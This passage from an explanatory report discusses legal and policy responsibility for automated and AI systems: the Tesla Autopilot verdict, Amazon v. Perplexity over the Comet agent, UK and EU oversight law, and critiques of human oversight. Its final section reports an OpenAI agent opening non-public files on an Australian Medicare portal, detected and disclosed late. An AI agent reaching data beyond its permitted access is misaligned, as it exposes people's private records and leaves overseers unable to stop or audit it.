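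In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and assigned the larger share to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's part of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Because these make up more than four-fifths of the widely reported $243 million total, the 33% is a better guide to how the jurors divided the blame.

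Tesla's point about the accelerator is strong against the claim about the brakes, since a car can hardly stop for a driver who is pressing the accelerator, but weaker against the claim about strikeouts. The car had detected 23 times that this driver was not doing the job its design depended on, and Tesla had chosen to let him start again at once. Nobody can know whether a longer lockout would have saved Benavides. McGee might have groped for his phone in any car, although a driver who has to steer for himself has more reason to look up.

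The verdict was the first from a federal jury about a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla had won two earlier trials in California (Insurance Journal, 2025), and it may still win this one. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In November 2026 it was still asking that court to vacate the $243 million verdict (Curley, 2026).

The two sides also disagree about how such verdicts affect safety. Tesla predicts that manufacturers will abandon safety features if juries punish them when a driver misuses one. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies, in a brief described in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026), that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products. The effect probably depends on the defect. A longer lockout is a cheap software change, so the threat of damages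 seems more likely to make manufacturers adopt it than to make them stop selling driver assistance.

In the Tempe crash, by comparison, prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentages, but a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Unlike a driver, who is in the car, the user of a shopping agent may be doing something else when the agent enters a website. Courts have disagreed about whether the user or the agent's maker is the visitor. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon said Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop. Its main claim relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without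 authorisation.

In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). On this view, a site's owner can refuse access to the maker of an assistant even if a customer has allowed it.

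On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes how Comet works. The browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, the court held that it was the user who accessed the site.

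The judges wrote that the software could not be the "whoever" in the statute because, however advanced the assistant was, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes this passage and the limits the judges placed on it. They were interpreting one word on the facts before them, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law. They also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

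Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court declined on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court. On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended complaint but allowed its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The August ruling would be a weaker precedent for any assistant that contacted a shop from its maker's servers.

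The assistant is a tool only in the court's narrow sense, because a user who asks it to buy batteries does not choose which pages it opens or which brand it puts in the basket. The court treated her as the visitor, which gave her the legal position of someone who had clicked every link herself. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments added to McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users, since Amazon might sue them instead of Perplexity. Few people would check a shop's terms before sending an agent there.

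Calling the software a "tool" did not by itself determine who was responsible for what it did. In Moffatt, the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of a website and ordered the company that had put it there to pay. The company that made the assistant in the Perplexity case escaped this particular claim because the court treated the assistant as the user's instrument. Both decisions ruled out the software as the responsible party, but which person or company was responsible depended on who had put it to work and for whom.

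### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

A legislature can make that choice in advance. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for the driving away from the person in the driver's seat, but only if the vehicle can travel safely and legally under the control of its own equipment, with no one monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A car with a Level 2 system such as Autopilot could not qualify, because its driver has to monitor it all the time.

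Each approved vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. She still has other duties, such as having insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey.

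The Act deals mainly with regulation and criminal offences. For example, it makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that could lead people to think it can safely drive itself unmonitored. Compensation is covered by an earlier law, from 2018, which makes the insurer pay the victims of a crash that an insured car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under such a system, Angulo would not have had to wait for a jury to decide how much the design had contributed to his injuries.

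Responsibility is harder to assign during a takeover. When the car asks the user-in-charge to take control, her immunity lasts through a transition period and then ends. Drivers in Merat's experiment took more than half a minute to steer steadily again, so a short transition period would make people responsible for driving before they could do it well. The government aims to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027, and courts have not yet tested these rules.

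### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include software for hiring staff and assessing creditworthiness. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

The article lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate:

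- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

When a system identifies people remotely by features such as their faces, two competent people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

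These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 is more realistic than simply requiring "a human in the loop", since it mentions automation bias and requires the power to override. But it sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could refuse any command, yet they let most of the dangerous ones through. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple training did not remove the bias. A provider might therefore satisfy most of Article 14's list with a system whose overseers miss most of its mistakes.

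The article also does not specify who compensates the victims of those mistakes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers part of this gap because it expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made without any human involvement, some stressed that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot do what most of the policies call for.

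Green argues that the policy gives false reassurance if the overseers can't catch the errors. It can then legitimise a system that an agency should never have bought. A welfare agency that wants to use an unreliable fraud detector, for example, can make the purchase look safe by pointing to the caseworker who reviews each score. When the system wrongly cuts off a family's benefits, the agency and the vendor can say that a person made the final decision.

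One reply is that, beyond Article 14, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test for accuracy and document how the system works, so an overseer should not be the only protection against a faulty product. But providers often assess their own compliance, so this reply depends on how well regulators check them.

Another reply is that people do more than detect errors. A caseworker can listen to a claimant who says her records have been mixed up with someone else's, and can find out facts that were never entered into the system. Green's evidence is strongest against using reviewers to filter out bad outputs, and is less relevant to a right to reach a person who can look at a case afresh.

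Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. Requiring evidence is practical, because an agency could plant known errors in a trial and count how many its staff catch. Public review would slow down routine purchases, and it has no obvious counterpart in a private company.

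### The moral crumple zone

While Green worries about the systems that a human reviewer makes acceptable, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is concerned with what happens to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame, even with little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

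One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the plant's controls signaled the valve to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They initially received much of the blame. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. One of them held the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Elish argues that public accounts focused more on his error than on the automation that had left the crew poorly prepared to take over.

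Her idea allows that the nearest person can be at fault. McGee was speeding and looking for his phone, and the operator in Tempe was streaming a television show. To show that someone was a crumple zone, a critic has to compare the blame that person received with the control they had. The Benavides jury did roughly that when it divided responsibility between the driver and the designer.

The person nearest to the machine may also be a customer. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its site, which would have made a grieving passenger responsible for checking the airline's software. Comet's users could be in a similar position if shops enforce their terms against them. Neither Moffatt nor Comet's users helped design the software or had the training that a pilot or plant operator gets.

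### Capping autonomy at accountability

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) propose that an organisation decide who answers for an agent's actions before switching it on. They separate what an agent can do from what it may do, as employers do with staff. An engineer may be able to order a new pump but still need a signature. Their rule is that an agent's allowed autonomy should not exceed the accountability its organisation is prepared to accept. They define five levels of autonomy and briefly describe the human role at each.

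| Allowed level | Human role | What the agent may do | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | One small task when a person calls on it | An error that the same person corrects |
| A2 | Instructions on | Recommend, while people carry out every action | Bad advice that leads to a worse decision |
| A3 | Eyes on | Several steps, with approval, a way back or other mitigation | An unwanted action |
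| A4 | Mind on | Whole workflows towards a goal, within limits set beforehand | A mistake in the design or the limits |
| A5 | Mind off | Run operations under a policy | A failure of governance |

A reviewer first assesses the agent's capability, which sets the highest level it could have. She then asks whether the organisation can accept the risk at that level, given the possible impact and whether anyone could reverse the agent's actions. If it can't, she moves down a level and asks again. An agent that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay between A1 and A3. A coding agent that saves its changes in a version-control system can work at A3 because people can restore the old code. An agent that sends commands to a chemical process does not meet the condition because people cannot reverse its actions in the same way.

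This answers part of Elish's concern. A company that places an agent at A4 has stated in advance that failures will come from its own design, so it can't easily blame an employee for missing a step nobody asked her to watch. It also gives the agencies Green discusses a decision to justify before they buy.

The levels are less reliable as a measure of harm. Air Canada's chatbot only gave information, which is A2 at most, and the airline still had to pay compensation for the chatbot's advice. At A1, the user can correct a wrong calculation but not a payment already sent to a stranger. A3 depends on supervision that may not actually happen. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, by April 2026 nobody was reviewing almost a third of the proposed code changes. An organisation that can't show that its supervisors catch errors should probably treat an A3 agent as A4.

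An owner can also accept accountability in a policy document without being able to pay for the harm, and an outsider who is harmed had no part in the company's assessment. The cap would mean more if the owner had to state it in money. Suppose an agent can issue 100 refunds a day of up to $200 each, and so lose up to $20,000 a day. An owner who has set aside $5,000 could let it issue 25 refunds before someone checks them. The worst loss from refunds is easy to calculate, but it is much harder to put a dollar figure on the harm when an agent opens a private file it should not have opened.

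### Files on an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI noticed later, and told the Australian government later still. Until it noticed, the company could not stop the agent or work out what it had read. The government could not close the gap in the portal or warn anyone the files concerned until it learned of the access, either from OpenAI or from its own logs.

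Liability rules are of limited use during those intervals because they assign responsibility only after the files are open. The delegation pattern would make whoever set the agent to work responsible for what it did, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would place responsibility on the user, if there was one. A person who had to operate a tool herself would at least have seen the page and could have closed it.

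The incident also shows a weakness in rules that require human approval only for actions such as payments and deletions. Nobody can undo the disclosure of a confidential file, yet Safin and Balta's scale of access places reading outside sources below writing even an easily undone draft, on the reasonable assumption that reading changes nothing. For unattended work, a designer therefore has to limit what an agent can open as well as what it can change, and have the system alert someone on duty when the agent reaches a page it was not meant to access.

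A legal duty to report helps only with the delay between discovering a problem and reporting it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, an organisation normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after becoming aware of a personal data breach. A company that seldom checks what its agents have done discovers a breach later, so the 72 hours also start later.
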